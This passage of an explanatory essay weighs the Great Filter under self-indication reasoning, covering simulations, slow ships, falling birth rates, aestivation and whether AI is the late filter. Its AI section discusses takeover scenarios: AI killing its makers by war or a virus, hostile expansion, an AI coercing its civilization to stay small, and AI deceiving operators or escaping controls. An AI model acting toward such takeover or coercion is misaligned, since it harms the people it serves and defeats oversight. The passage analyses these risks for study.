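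Supporters of the doomsday argument can't easily dismiss this as an abuse of tiny probabilities because, as Xu points out, they already accept the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning when it favours a late filter. Switching to Neal's FNC doesn't help much either. It gives the same results as SIA as long as exact duplicates of your memories are unlikely, but in Xu's view it then predicts simulations on such a scale that many duplicates would exist. Rejecting SIA would remove both this route to the simulation hypothesis and Grace's reason to expect a late filter. Xu and Shulman don't endorse SIA and prefer an approach closer to ADT.

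### Acting as if we were not simulated

Grace's conclusion still holds if we are not simulated. In that case, only the 1/q in the bracket applies to us, and the average chance of expanding in the example is again 0.002, however many simulations exist elsewhere. In the forum discussion of Xu's post, some readers replied that this conditional forecast may be the one to act on, even if we are probably simulated. An unsimulated civilization might influence billions of years of history, while the inhabitants of a short simulation can influence little outside it.

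Tomasik quotes a similar point by Michael Vassar, that someone who believes he is Napoleon should act like Napoleon, even if everyone with that belief is in a mental institution, because his actions matter a great deal if he is right.

But good deeds in a simulation count too, and there could be an enormous number of simulations. Tomasik compares an effort to shape the far future, which he assumes works only outside a simulation, with an effort to reduce suffering now, which every sufficiently detailed copy of us repeats. He estimates their relative value as

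far-future effort ÷ short-term effort = T × D ÷ (E/N + F)

T is how much more a unit of future experience matters than a unit of present experience. He guesses 10⁴, because future experience may be more intense and easier to control. D, which he puts at 10⁻³, is a discount for the difficulty of influencing the distant future. E/N is the ratio of all the experience on Earth in the next century or two to the amount an average civilization eventually creates, and could be 10⁻³⁰ or less. F is the share of that later experience that belongs to detailed simulations of planets at our stage.

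The far-future effort is worth 10³¹ times as much if F is zero, and 10⁷ times as much with Tomasik's guess of 10⁻⁶ for F. Simulations therefore remove 24 of the 31 orders of magnitude, but the unsimulated case still dominates. He warns that other plausible inputs could reverse the comparison.

Even if Tomasik's guesses are right, the reply preserves only part of the practical use of Grace's argument. A follower of SIA should still believe that we are almost certainly simulated and that late filters may or may not be common outside the simulation. When the conditional forecast is used to guide action, the same cancellation occurs as under ADT. We can shape the far future on a large scale only if we expand, so worlds with large late filters lose the extra weight that SIA gave them.

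Someone who cares mainly about people alive now avoids this cancellation but has no reason to ignore the simulations, since the people in them would be just as conscious. Efforts that could add a fixed amount to q are again the exception, so people trying to remove a late filter may have good reason to assume both that we are not simulated and that the filter is severe.

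## Late filters that are not catastrophes

q measures only how often civilizations at our stage go on to expand, so a small q need not mean extinction. Grace's argument could be right about the filter even if we have little to fear. Whether we do depends on whether any harmless cause could stop almost every civilization from expanding, and on how SIA divides the extra probability it gives late filters between harmless causes and disasters.

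### One exception is enough

A reason why one civilization never visited Earth may not explain why none of a million did. Michael Hart made this point in 1975 with the imaginary inhabitants of Vega III, who might well have had no interest in visiting Earth in 600,000 BC. To explain why nobody has come, we would have to assume that they never became interested later, and that the inhabitants of every other planet were never interested either. Wright and colleagues (2014), who introduced the Ĝ search for waste heat, call the mistake of assuming such uniform behavior the "monocultural fallacy". They also apply it to groups within a species, since most Europeans before the fifteenth century had no wish to cross the Atlantic, but a few did cross it.

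Suppose a million groups over a civilization's whole history could each launch a self-copying probe. If each independently has a small chance r of doing so, the civilization's chance q of expanding is about a million times r. For q to be as low as one in a million, r would have to be one in a trillion. In *Fermi's Paradox*, a 2009 review, Ćirković therefore prefers explanations that rely on few independent causes. A gamma-ray burst that sterilizes much of a galaxy is a better candidate than thousands of separate nuclear wars.

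A cause that doesn't stop every civilization can still be part of a large filter. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* remarks that if only 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves, this would do little to explain the silence. But it would still be a late filter that cuts their number by a factor of 100, and other obstacles could account for the rest of the reduction.

How rare the exceptions must be also depends on how many quiet neighbours one assumes there are. Hanson and colleagues write R for the number of quiet civilizations per expanding one, so R is 1/q. The table gives their thresholds, assuming six hard steps and expansion at nearly the speed of light.

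| To expect one other quiet civilization | R must exceed |
|---|---|
| active where its light could be reaching us now | 1,000 |
| at any past time in our galaxy | 10,000 |
| active in our galaxy now | 10 million |

The top and bottom rows assume that quiet civilizations last a million years. If they last only 10,000 years, the bottom threshold rises to a billion. Slower expansion lowers the thresholds, and expansion at half the speed of light lowers them by a factor of four to eight. When a member of Hanson's group asked Twitter users about humanity's prospects, the median answer implied an R of about 2.5, far below all of these thresholds. SIA weights each value of R in proportion to R, which is the same as the earlier division by q.

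Anyone who thinks that even one harmless, non-expanding civilization exists in our galaxy today must accept that fewer than one civilization in ten million expands. But the thresholds apply only if expanding civilizations appear often enough to explain why humanity arose so early. If no civilization can expand, R has no upper limit.

### Slow ships

A physical barrier to interstellar travel would pass the test most easily, because it would stop even a determined minority. The evidence for such a barrier is weak. Humanity has already launched probes that are leaving the solar system at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, fast enough to cover the distance to the nearest stars in roughly 100,000 years.

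Wright and colleagues model a civilization that never improves on that speed. Each colony launches one ship every 10,000 years, and no ship travels further than about 33 light-years. The stars drift past one another about as fast as the ships fly, so each colony keeps coming within range of new stars, and the colonies mix through the galaxy like a gas. They fill it within 100 million to a billion years, at most a tenth of its age. This mixing would also carry colonies into the large empty regions that some theories predict would remain when clusters of colonies stop growing. The model's weak point is that a ship at that speed would have to last over 300,000 years to cover its full range. Wright and colleagues see no physical reason why probes couldn't fly at least ten times faster.

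Slow travel shrinks the filter that needs explaining. At a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, even the journey from the Andromeda galaxy would take 25 billion years, longer than the universe has existed. Only the hundred billion or so stars in our galaxy would then matter, so the ceiling on e × q would rise from Hanson's 10⁻²² to about 10⁻¹¹. That would still leave half of the filter's orders of magnitude to explain.

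### Choosing to stay at home

A decision not to expand has to come before the first successful colony. Wright and colleagues point out that no government can hold colonies to a common policy once they are further apart than light can travel in a lifetime. The civilization would have to prevent every launch from its home planet for as long as anyone there could attempt one.

A world government with good surveillance might be able to enforce a ban on space colonization, and there is some reason to expect such governments. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that powerful technologies may destroy civilizations that can't coordinate, leaving mainly those that can. But almost every such government would have to want the ban. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that once automated industry in space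 makes expansion cheap, sending out backups is so useful that not every civilization would refuse, though the result might be hard to see from afar. It concludes that probably no old, stable civilization within reach of us ever got to that point.

### Growth that cannot last

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest that civilizations can't keep growing exponentially because they run out of resources, so each one slows down or collapses. The slow ones would not have reached us yet, and any that filled the galaxy before collapsing would have left ruins that nobody has found. Human history has examples of both outcomes. The !Kung San population of the Kalahari has not grown exponentially, and resource depletion probably contributed to a steep fall in Easter Island's population. Haqq-Misra and Baum don't claim to have proved that this is why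 we see no other civilizations.

The dispute is about whether colonization needs a growing population. In an older model, William Newman and Carl Sagan assumed that it does, and found that a civilization with no population growth could take 10 billion years to fill the galaxy, about as long as the galaxy has existed. In the slow-ship model, colonies launch ships for any reason, and launching one every 10,000 years is compatible with a stable population. The slow-ship model's assumption seems better, since a ship could hardly carry enough people to relieve crowding at home.

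Unsustainable colonies can also spread if they send out new ones before they collapse. Wright and colleagues compare them to the early human tribes that left Africa, which could occupy a continent even if many of them exhausted their own land. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) also rejects the sustainability explanation if the limit stops only some civilizations before they start colonizing. This conclusion relies on the paper's own theory that little traffic can pass between stars.

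A limit that always struck before the first colony would avoid these objections. In *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, Wong and Bartlett (2022) propose one based on the growth of cities. A city's energy use rises faster than its population, which leads to crises that only innovation can postpone, and the time between crises keeps shrinking. Once a whole planet functions as one connected city, a crisis eventually arrives before the innovation needed to postpone it. The civilization then burns out, unless it foresees this and gives up growth for stability. A published reply, *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, argues that this underestimates the chance of continued growth with periods of reorganization. The theory would also have to rule out the launch of even one colony ship during the centuries of rapid innovation before the crisis.

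### Populations that shrink away

Extinction itself could be peaceful. *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) proposes that the Great Filter is falling birth rates, which would lead to a "quiet, benign extinction event". A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. Dougan extrapolates the worldwide decline to a long-run average of 1.35, which makes each generation about 64% as large as the one before. The population would then fall tenfold roughly every 150 years and drop below 10,000 shortly after the year 3000. With 0.6 children per woman, it would drop below 10,000 in 2434.

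He expects the same elsewhere because any technological species would dominate its planet, reduce infant mortality, learn to control reproduction and become comfortable enough to prefer other pursuits. This is plausible for the average member of a species, but extinction requires that no group keeps having larger families. Suppose that 10 million of 10 billion people belong to a community that averages three children per woman, and that the children go on to have equally large families. The community grows by 43% per generation while everyone else declines at Dougan's rate. After about 250 years, the two groups are equal in size at around 220 million each, and the total population soon starts to rise.

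This recovery depends on the children staying. If more than 30% of each generation adopted the majority's habits, the community would shrink too. Dougan points out that no advanced economy has reversed a falling fertility trend, so the majority's influence could be very strong. But depopulation would be a large late filter only if every such group on almost every planet also declined before anyone launched a self-copying probe. Dougan argues that machines won't succeed their makers, because they will remain unconscious tools and stop working once their makers are gone. His evidence is that we don't see any machines colonizing the galaxy, but this assumes that depopulation explains the silence. A probe also wouldn't need to be conscious to copy itself.

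### Waiting for a colder universe

Some civilizations may have expanded but stayed hidden. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes a scenario in which they gather around the black hole at the centre of the galaxy, where time passes more slowly, and avoid attention because the best orbits are scarce. Concealment, like refusal to expand, has to be universal, since even one civilization that didn't hide would be visible.

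The most detailed proposal of this kind is aestivation, which means sleeping through a hot season. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that old civilizations have claimed large regions of space and are now dormant, because computation will take far less energy in the distant future.

Their argument starts from Landauer's principle. A memory bit that could equally well hold a 0 or a 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Resetting it to 0 removes that entropy, and by the second law of thermodynamics at least as much must appear somewhere else. Adding entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes an amount of heat equal to T times the entropy, so erasing one bit costs at least

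E = kT ln 2

At the present temperature of the cosmic background radiation, about 3 degrees above absolute zero (3 K), that is 3 × 10⁻²³ joules. The background cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will be fainter than the radiation that accelerating expansion itself produces, which has a constant temperature of 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. After that, there is nothing more to wait for. The gain from waiting is the ratio of the two temperatures:

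3 ÷ (2.7 × 10⁻³⁰) ≈ 10³⁰

By this reckoning, the mass-energy of Earth alone, spent at that time, would pay for more computation than burning the entire observable universe today.

Computers can save some energy by working reversibly. They keep every intermediate result, copy out the answer, and then run the calculation backwards to clear the memory. But correcting errors and creating blank memory still require erasure, which uses energy, so even the most efficient civilization eventually runs out.

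The full factor of 10³⁰ is an upper limit, because at the lowest temperature, radiating away the heat from a single erasure would take around 10¹⁷ years. Sandberg and his co-authors consider 10⁻⁸ K more realistic, a temperature the background will reach in about 270 billion years. Waiting until then would still multiply the number of erasures by about 300 million. The sleepers could leave the stars shining in the meantime, because a star like the Sun radiates away less than a thousandth of its mass in its lifetime.

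### Why waiting brings no such gain

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, accept Landauer's principle but argue that the entropy can go into anything that isn't yet as disordered as its energy allows, not just the background radiation. The resource that runs out is negentropy, the gap between a system's entropy S and the maximum for its energy, S_max.

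Take two objects, one hot and one cold. An engine running between them can power a machine that moves entropy out of a computer's memory and into the cold object. This clears the memory and brings the two temperatures closer together. In the ideal case, one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, until the temperatures are equal:

number of erasures = (S_max − S) ÷ (k ln 2)

The temperature of the background doesn't appear in this formula, so a civilization loses nothing by erasing now. Sandberg and colleagues in effect assume a store that can supply huge amounts of energy but absorb almost no entropy. The real universe is full of matter at different temperatures, which can absorb a great deal of entropy.

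Waiting would pay only if a civilization had taken control of all the matter it could reach and had used up every temperature difference within it. The one remaining difference would then be between the matter, at temperature T_R, and the background, at temperature T. The number of erasures this allows is proportional to

T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)

With the matter at 300 K and the background at 3 K, this comes to 94. If the civilization waits until the background reaches 0.03 K, it comes to 9,990, about a hundred times as much. A civilization that took its 94 immediately would cool its matter to 3 K. It could then keep cooling the matter in small steps as the background cooled, but it would gain almost nothing, because each step yields an amount proportional to the square of the temperature drop.

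Even at that stage, instead of sleeping, the civilization could trap some of the background radiation in an insulated container and use the temperature difference between the container and its other matter. It could repeat this for as long as it found more matter to build with. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe is another reason to take over as much of it as possible rather than lie low.

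In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson adds that running computers slowly does save energy, because the energy used per operation falls roughly in proportion to the time allowed for it. But anyone who wants to run slowly for a long time should start as soon as possible. Sandberg confirmed that the critics summarized the original argument fairly, and they seem right about the thermodynamics. Both models leave out how thinly the background radiation will eventually be spread, which could undermine both the argument and the reply.

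Aestivation would have trouble with the universality test even if the physics worked. Sandberg and his co-authors concede that it "only takes one unusual civilization (or group within it)" to spoil an explanation of this kind. They answer that a sleeping civilization would leave machines to guard its resources, and these might stop newcomers from launching self-copying probes. One such enforcer could keep millions of galaxies quiet without any agreement among their civilizations. For us, this would be a late filter imposed by somebody else, and it need not kill anyone. But if waiting brings no gain, the enforcer needs some other reason to leave its territory looking untouched.

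Sandberg and colleagues also suggest that SIA favours their hypothesis, since waiting allows far more observers to exist eventually. That advantage disappears once we account for living in the early universe, unless the later observers simulate people like us.

### How much of the shift is extinction risk

It is tempting to assign the whole shift to causes like these and stop worrying about extinction. Olson and Ord argue that this doesn't work. They split q into factors, q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, each of which is the chance of getting past one obstacle that every human-stage civilization has to face. If the priors on these factors are independent, dividing by q divides each prior by its own factor. With two factors,

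P(q₁) × P(q₂) ÷ (q₁ × q₂) = [P(q₁) ÷ q₁] × [P(q₂) ÷ q₂]

Let q₁ be the chance of surviving until expansion is possible, and q₂ the chance that a survivor expands. Suppose q₁ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and q₂ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.001.

| Survival, q₁ | Expansion if it survives, q₂ | q | Before SIA | After SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 25% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 25% | 0.2% |
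| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 25% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 25% | 90% |

SIA makes us almost certain that survivors rarely expand, but it also raises the probability of the low survival rate from 50% to 90%. This lowers our average chance of surviving from 50% to 18%. The odds shift nine to one toward the low survival rate whether q₂ is 0.5 or 0.001, so finding a harmless reason why survivors stay at home would not undo this shift.

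The result is different if the harmless cause and the disaster are rival explanations, only one of which can be true. Suppose they are equally strong and that extinction occurs only in the top row.

| Explanation | Chance of expanding | Before SIA | After SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearly everyone dies out | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 19% |
| nearly everyone survives but stays at home | 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 77% |
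| neither | 1 in 2 | 95% | 4% |

SIA multiplies the probabilities of the two strong explanations by the same factor, so the harmless one, staying at home, remains four times as likely as extinction. The risk of extinction still rises from 1% to 19%, but most of the added probability goes to staying at home.

The two examples differ because independent obstacles can both be severe. A world where few civilizations survive and few survivors expand has the smallest q, so SIA boosts it the most. The prior in the example with rivals excludes that world.

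Real obstacles probably come one after another, as in Olson and Ord's product, but they may not be independent. Suppose strong world governments prevent self-destruction and also forbid colonization. If the only two possibilities are the safe, stay-at-home world in the third row of the first table and the dangerous, expansive one in the second row, SIA raises the odds of the safe world from even to 56 to 1. Our chance of surviving *rises* from 50% to 89%.

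A perfect barrier to interstellar travel is another exception, because the effect of dividing by q levels off when q is tiny. If nobody can cross between the stars, extinctions free no extra space, so SIA does not favour a low survival rate. As an example, we can add a 1% prior probability that interstellar travel is impossible to the four worlds of the first table. We also assume that any expansion proceeds at half the speed of light, and that human-stage civilizations can be as common as 10⁴ in Olson and Ord's units. SIA then raises the probability that travel is impossible to about 85%, and our chance of surviving is 45% instead of 18%.

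SIA raises the probability of a catastrophe that nobody ever survives just as much as it raises that of impossible travel. If both had a prior probability of 1%, each would end up at 46%, and our chance of surviving would fall to about 24%. The forecast then depends largely on which of the two is more plausible before the update. A law of physics that ruled out travel would allow no exceptions, while a catastrophe would have to leave no survivors on any of an enormous number of planets.

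## Whether AI could be the late filter

A nuclear war or an engineered plague that killed everyone would leave nothing behind that could build a spacecraft. Artificial intelligence (AI) could be a different kind of catastrophe, because a system able to destroy its makers might also be able to spread across the stars in their place. Whether AI could be the late filter therefore depends on what happens after a takeover as well as on whether one happens. There are three outcomes to keep apart:

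- hostile expansion, in which AI destroys its makers and then spreads through space
- a dead end, in which AI destroys its makers but never spreads, because it perishes with them, breaks down later or stays where it is
- friendly expansion, in which AI helps its makers to spread

An outcome counts as a filter only if nothing goes on to expand through the galaxy. Expansion by a hostile AI would be as bad for us as any other extinction, but it would change the galaxy as visibly as friendly expansion and leave as little room for new civilizations. Both kinds of expansion therefore count towards q.

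### Why SIA counts against an AI expansion

Grace applied her argument to AI later in 2010. If Earth is about to produce an AI that takes over everything within reach, our star is about to pass the entire filter. Apparently nobody else within range has got that far, so the whole filter must lie behind us, and very few other civilizations can have reached our stage. SIA gives more weight to worlds where many have, so it lowers the probability of such an AI, whether friendly or hostile.

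Suppose you give a probability of 90% to worlds where expansion is common, with q = 0.6, and the other 10% to worlds where a late filter reduces q to one in a million. In both, hostile AI accounts for half of all expansions. SIA divides each probability by q, which gives these weights:

- expansion common: 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5
- expansion rare: 0.1 ÷ 10⁻⁶ = 100,000

The probability that expansion is common falls from 90% to 0.0015%. The chance that Earth produces a hostile expansion is then

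- before SIA: 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 27%
- after SIA: 0.000015 × 0.3 + 0.0000005 ≈ 0.000005, or five in a million

The probability of a friendly expansion falls by the same amount. The SIA update depends only on the total q, so the two outcomes remain equally likely.

This also limits what we can infer about the safety of AI from the empty sky. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a forum post, treats the silence as evidence against an AI catastrophe. In a reply, a commenter asks whether an AI that destroyed its makers would be more likely to expand than makers who survived. If both are equally likely to expand, the silence counts equally against both. But suppose every hostile AI expands, while only 1% of surviving civilizations do. If 90% of civilizations lose control of AI, q is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.901. If only 10% do, q is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.109. SIA then favours the safer world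 by about eight to one.

Without SIA, the effect is much smaller. On the estimates in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, silence can raise the odds of a late filter by a factor of about three at most, which would lower the 27% only to about 22%. Under SSA, Grace finds that the answer depends on whether AIs belong in your reference class. If they do, it would be surprising to find yourself among the few humans who came before them, so SSA counts strongly against an AI expansion. If only humans belong, SSA makes an early replacement by AI more likely, as in the classic doomsday argument. Simulated observers weaken the shift here too.

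SIA also gives no reassurance about dead-end worlds, where AI destroys almost every civilization and then does not expand. Such worlds have a tiny q, so SIA raises their probability, as it does for other late filters. In the table, they make up part of the 10% where expansion is rare. In the rest of that 10%, something other than AI makes expansion rare.

| Prior probability of a dead-end world | Chance that AI destroys us, before SIA | After SIA |
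|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 27.1% | 1% |
| 3% | 30% | 30% |
| 5% | 32% | 50% |

SIA therefore makes AI look safer overall only to someone who assigned dead ends less than about three of the ten percentage points. Anyone who assigned them more should be more worried about AI than before.

### The missing machines

A forum post, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, reaches a related conclusion without SIA. It discusses Hanson's remark that the disaster that may await us "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". If many civilizations had reached our stage and then lost control to unfriendly AI (UFAI), meaning AI whose goals conflict with human flourishing, we should see the machines spreading, or they should already have destroyed us. So the more confident you are that the filter lies ahead, the less you should expect expanding AI to be the main danger, and vice versa.

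AI could still be dangerous. The post allows that perhaps one planet in 10¹⁰⁰ produces intelligent life, and that each civilization has only a one in ten chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. We would then face a 90% risk from AI even though almost the whole filter was behind us.

In *When two existential risks are better than one*, Miller uses Bayesian models to draw an odd consequence from this conflict. Convincing evidence for both a Great Filter ahead of us and an unfriendly AI may be better news than convincing evidence for only one of them, because the combination can make us doubt our own judgement. Suppose each danger has a 10% chance of being real, and they can't both be real. Suppose also that there is a 90% chance that we are good judges, who find a danger convincing exactly when it is real. Otherwise we are bad judges, who find each danger convincing half the time,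 whether or not it is real. If only one danger convinces us, the chance that we face either of them is about 83%. If both convince us, we must be bad judges, and the chance returns to the original 20%.

Some commenters on the UFAI post objected that hardly anyone would see very fast machines coming. At 99.9% of the speed of light, machines crossing our galaxy would arrive only 100 years behind their own light. Another commenter replied that the objection fails because colonization would have prevented our observations whether or not it was visible in advance, so it still matters that we evolved on a planet nobody had taken. This reply seems right, and it fits Olson and Ord's model.

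A better answer to the argument is that expansion could be slow and quiet. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* calculates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which is very little for a civilization with industry in space. One launch a year would cover the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years in 10,000 years. The probes would produce none of the waste heat that astronomers have looked for in other galaxies, and they could leave room for new civilizations to evolve.

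A hostile AI that spread in this way would be a late filter as defined here, since it would not visibly change the stars. But it would have to destroy its makers and yet spare the inhabitants of every other planet until they reached our stage, and it would be strange to expect nearly every AI to do both.

### Garrett's short-lived civilizations

The radio astronomer Michael Garrett makes the case for AI as the filter in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He assumes that other technological civilizations arise in our galaxy and that they all develop AI early in their technical history. AI improves quickly because it depends mainly on computation and data, whereas building a self-sustaining settlement on another planet requires overcoming limits on energy and materials, and could take many decades or even centuries. He concludes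 that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the abilities of its makers, arrives while each civilization still lives on one planet.

Garrett describes two ways AI could end a civilization. Rival groups might put AI in charge of weapons, and its rapid decisions could escalate a conflict into nuclear war. Or a superintelligence might find no use for biological beings that take up energy and space, and release a deadly virus. He estimates that civilizations typically last only 100 to 200 years after they start communicating by radio. In The Conversation, he gives a figure of less than 100 years. He counts from 1960, when humans became able to exchange signals between the stars, to 2040, the estimated arrival of superintelligence.

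He then uses the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilizations are transmitting at any one time. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fraction that pass each further step, and then by L, the number of years for which a civilization transmits. Garrett takes 0.1 per year for the astronomical terms and an optimistic 0.1 for life, intelligence and technology together:

N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 × L

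If civilizations transmit for 100 to 200 years (L in the Drake equation), only one or two in the galaxy are transmitting now, which is consistent with our failure to hear any.

However, the same figures imply that a new civilization appears every hundred years, which adds up to 100 million in our galaxy over ten billion years. A short L explains why we detect no signals from them today, but not why none of them, or their AIs, ever settled the galaxy. Explaining this requires that at most about one in 100 million led to an expansion, friendly or hostile.

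Garrett accepts that a machine civilization would be especially suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. He takes the absence of any such civilization as support for a filter that stops technological progress within a few centuries. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objects that a window of 100 to 200 years might apply to biological civilizations, but we should also see signs of the machines that replaced them. One reader asked what it would mean for the rest of the galaxy if just one superintelligence survived the collapse of its makers.

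The objection is strongest against the virus, which kills the makers and leaves the superintelligence intact. War fits the theory better. In his article for The Conversation, Garrett imagines competing military systems destroying a whole civilization, "including the AI systems themselves". But this would have to happen to practically every civilization, and before any AI could survive without its makers.

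Garrett (2025) has since suggested, in *Blink and you'll miss it*, an explanation that doesn't require mass extinction, which is that civilizations soon move on to technologies we can't detect. He supposes that a technology improves a millionfold between when we could first detect it and when we no longer could. That takes about 20 doublings, so the period of detection is about 20 times the doubling time. This is roughly 500 years if technology doubles every 25 years, as he estimates for the mid-to-late twentieth century, and 20 years if it doubles every year, which he considers possible for a civilization run by self-improving AI.

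Garrett calls this a "transcendence filter", because civilizations may survive long after we can no longer detect them. It could explain why we detect no radio signals, but it less easily explains why our solar system is untouched. Long-lived civilizations with rapidly improving technology have even more time and ability to expand, so something else would have to stop them from doing so.

### How an AI could stay at home

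An AI disaster that destroys both a civilization and its AI can be the late filter only if it happens early. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out that a filter is irrelevant to the Fermi paradox if it comes after a civilization has developed self-replicating probes, since the probes can carry on without their makers. Such probes need AI to function, so the disaster has to happen after AI becomes powerful enough to cause it but before the first successful launch.

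Within that period, AI could depend on its makers for electricity and repairs and stop working soon after they died, much as Dougan expects of all machines. That could happen by accident, or in a war that no side planned to fight to the end. A deliberate takeover is less likely to end this way, because a system that could defeat its makers could presumably wait until it no longer needed them.

An AI could also survive but have no interest in other stars. In the comments on *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, one reader argued that most hostile AIs would result from mistakes in building friendly ones or from weapons programmes, and that their designers would have given them goals that concerned only one planet. Another reader answered that more energy helps with almost any goal, so even these AIs would spread. The first replied that energy from other stars would arrive far too late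 to be much use at home.

That seems fair for an AI with a modest task. An AI that had to protect something for billions of years would have a different reason to leave, which is to prevent rivals from arising elsewhere.

AI might instead be the late filter by preventing expansion without killing anyone. *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* argues that large-scale industry in space requires enormous amounts of computation, and that a civilization with that much computation will build general AI first because its benefits come sooner. A dominant AI could then keep its civilization small by persuasion, coercion or eradication. According to the post, coercion is the most likely, because eradication works as a filter only if the AI kills its makers and also limits its own growth. A commenter pointed out that we see no large AI civilizations either, so the AIs must also restrain themselves or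 destroy themselves through conflicts and accidents.

Sergey Popov has proposed a gentler version, which *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* discusses. Civilizations hand their most complex decisions to AI, and a rational AI sees no point in expanding across the galaxy for prestige or romance. The paper's case for sending backups anyway comes down to a simple comparison. Let p be the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would end a civilization confined to one place, V the value the civilization attaches to surviving, and c the cost of sending backups. It should send them if

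p × V > c

With automated industry in space, c is tiny, so even a small p is enough to justify building backups. A civilization might still refuse to build them if it feared they would become rivals.

Like the harmless filters, a dead end has to hold almost everywhere, or "every single time", in the words of a comment on *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion*. Suppose AI destroys half of all human-stage civilizations and q is one in a million. Then at most one hostile AI in 500,000 can expand, even if the surviving civilizations never do.

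AIs on different planets would have makers with different bodies, politics and aims, so whatever led them to dead ends would have to be something they share despite those differences. The most obvious thing they would share is a use for energy and materials, which favours expansion. Dead ends might still account for a factor of ten or a hundred within a larger filter, enough to make AI a serious danger to us, but a factor of a million is much harder to believe.

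### If superhuman AI is close

The post *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* argues that the filter must come before a civilization can develop AI, because AI could easily colonize the universe. It concludes that if AI is easy to develop, the filter must be behind us, since we could have built AI already or could be about to, which leaves little room for a filter between us and AI.

When the post appeared in 2014, one could reasonably answer that AI might be very hard to build. That answer is now much weaker. By 2025 Garrett thought human-level AI might arrive before the end of the decade and superintelligence could follow extremely quickly, and many forecasters now expect superhuman AI within a few years.

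If the filter acts before superhuman AI arrives, then the sooner AI arrives, the higher the yearly risk must be. Suppose that superhuman AI always leads to expansion, and that only one in a million civilizations at our stage builds it. If AI is 100 years away and the yearly chance p of ruin is constant, then (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻⁶, so p is about 13%. If AI is ten years away, p is about 75%. Nothing in recent history suggests a background risk of that size.

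One commenter suggested that species might tend to die out just before developing AI. Another doubted this, because the fatal technology would have to come directly before superintelligence in nearly all civilizations, and different civilizations would make discoveries in different orders.

Anyone who accepts SIA and expects superhuman AI soon should put most of the late filter after its arrival. War and depopulation are less plausible explanations if they would have to happen within a decade. The remaining candidates have to stop AI from spreading, and they include an absolute barrier to interstellar travel, a ban that AI enforces, and a dead end. Short forecasts therefore strengthen the case for dead ends relative to other late filters, but they don't solve the problem of universality.

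A follower of SIA might also question whether AI could colonize the universe so easily. One commenter on the 2014 post argued that this claim needs an unusually high standard of proof, because a Great Filter already implies that something surprising happens somewhere, and we may have misunderstood some astrophysics.

Direct evidence about AI systems, such as a finding that one deceives its operators or can escape their controls, holds no matter how many civilizations have reached our stage. Testing these systems can also help show whether AI would be hostile or friendly. SIA can address that question only if hostile and friendly AIs differ in how often they expand through space.

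The reassurance about hostile expansion is no more secure than SIA itself, either. Someone who is 90% confident in SIA, and would otherwise keep the original 27%, should put the chance of a hostile expansion from Earth at

0.9 × 0.000005 + 0.1 × 0.27 ≈ 2.7%

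## Observations that would change the estimate

Tests of AI systems provide evidence about one candidate for the late filter. Observations of other planets, galaxies and spacecraft can help show whether the filter is late. How much these observations change the estimate often depends on whether you accept SIA.

### Life on Mars

Bostrom hopes that Mars is sterile. If life began independently on two planets in one solar system, it must have begun millions of times across the galaxy, so the origin of life can't be the main part of the filter. The filter would have to come later, perhaps after the human stage. More complex life would be worse news because it would rule out more of the early steps as the main part of the filter. Bostrom writes that the fossil of a vertebrate-like creature would be "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover".

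In his view, life on Earth doesn't settle how easily life starts, because every observer lives on a planet with life. Mars is a fairer sample because we could examine it whether or not life had started there. But a follower of SIA already treats our existence as evidence that life starts easily, and so has less to learn from Mars.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the filter is the origin of life, a 20% chance that it lies between microbes and animals, a 10% chance that it lies between animals and people, and a 10% chance that it lies ahead. Suppose also that a late filter lets a million times as many planets reach our stage as an early one, and that Mars had a 20% chance of producing microbes if life starts easily.

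| Finding on Mars | Chance that the filter is behind us, without SIA | With SIA |
|---|---|---|
| nothing known yet | 90% | 9 in a million |
| no life, past or present | 91% | 10 in a million |
| independent microbes | 75% | 3 in a million |
| independent animals | 50% | 1 in a million |

Finding microbes on Mars would divide the odds of an early filter by three with or without SIA, but someone who accepts SIA already gives an early filter almost no probability, so their estimate would barely change in absolute terms. Finding Mars sterile would be only slightly good news even without SIA, since Mars could easily be sterile in a galaxy full of life.

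A long run of sterile planets would change the estimate more, but SIA would still imply a large filter ahead. If astronomers examined a thousand suitable planets and found them all lifeless, life would be unlikely to start on many more than one in a thousand. SIA would then favour values of e just below that limit. With Hanson's figure of 10⁻²² for e × q, the ceiling on q would rise from about 10⁻²² to about 10⁻¹⁹.

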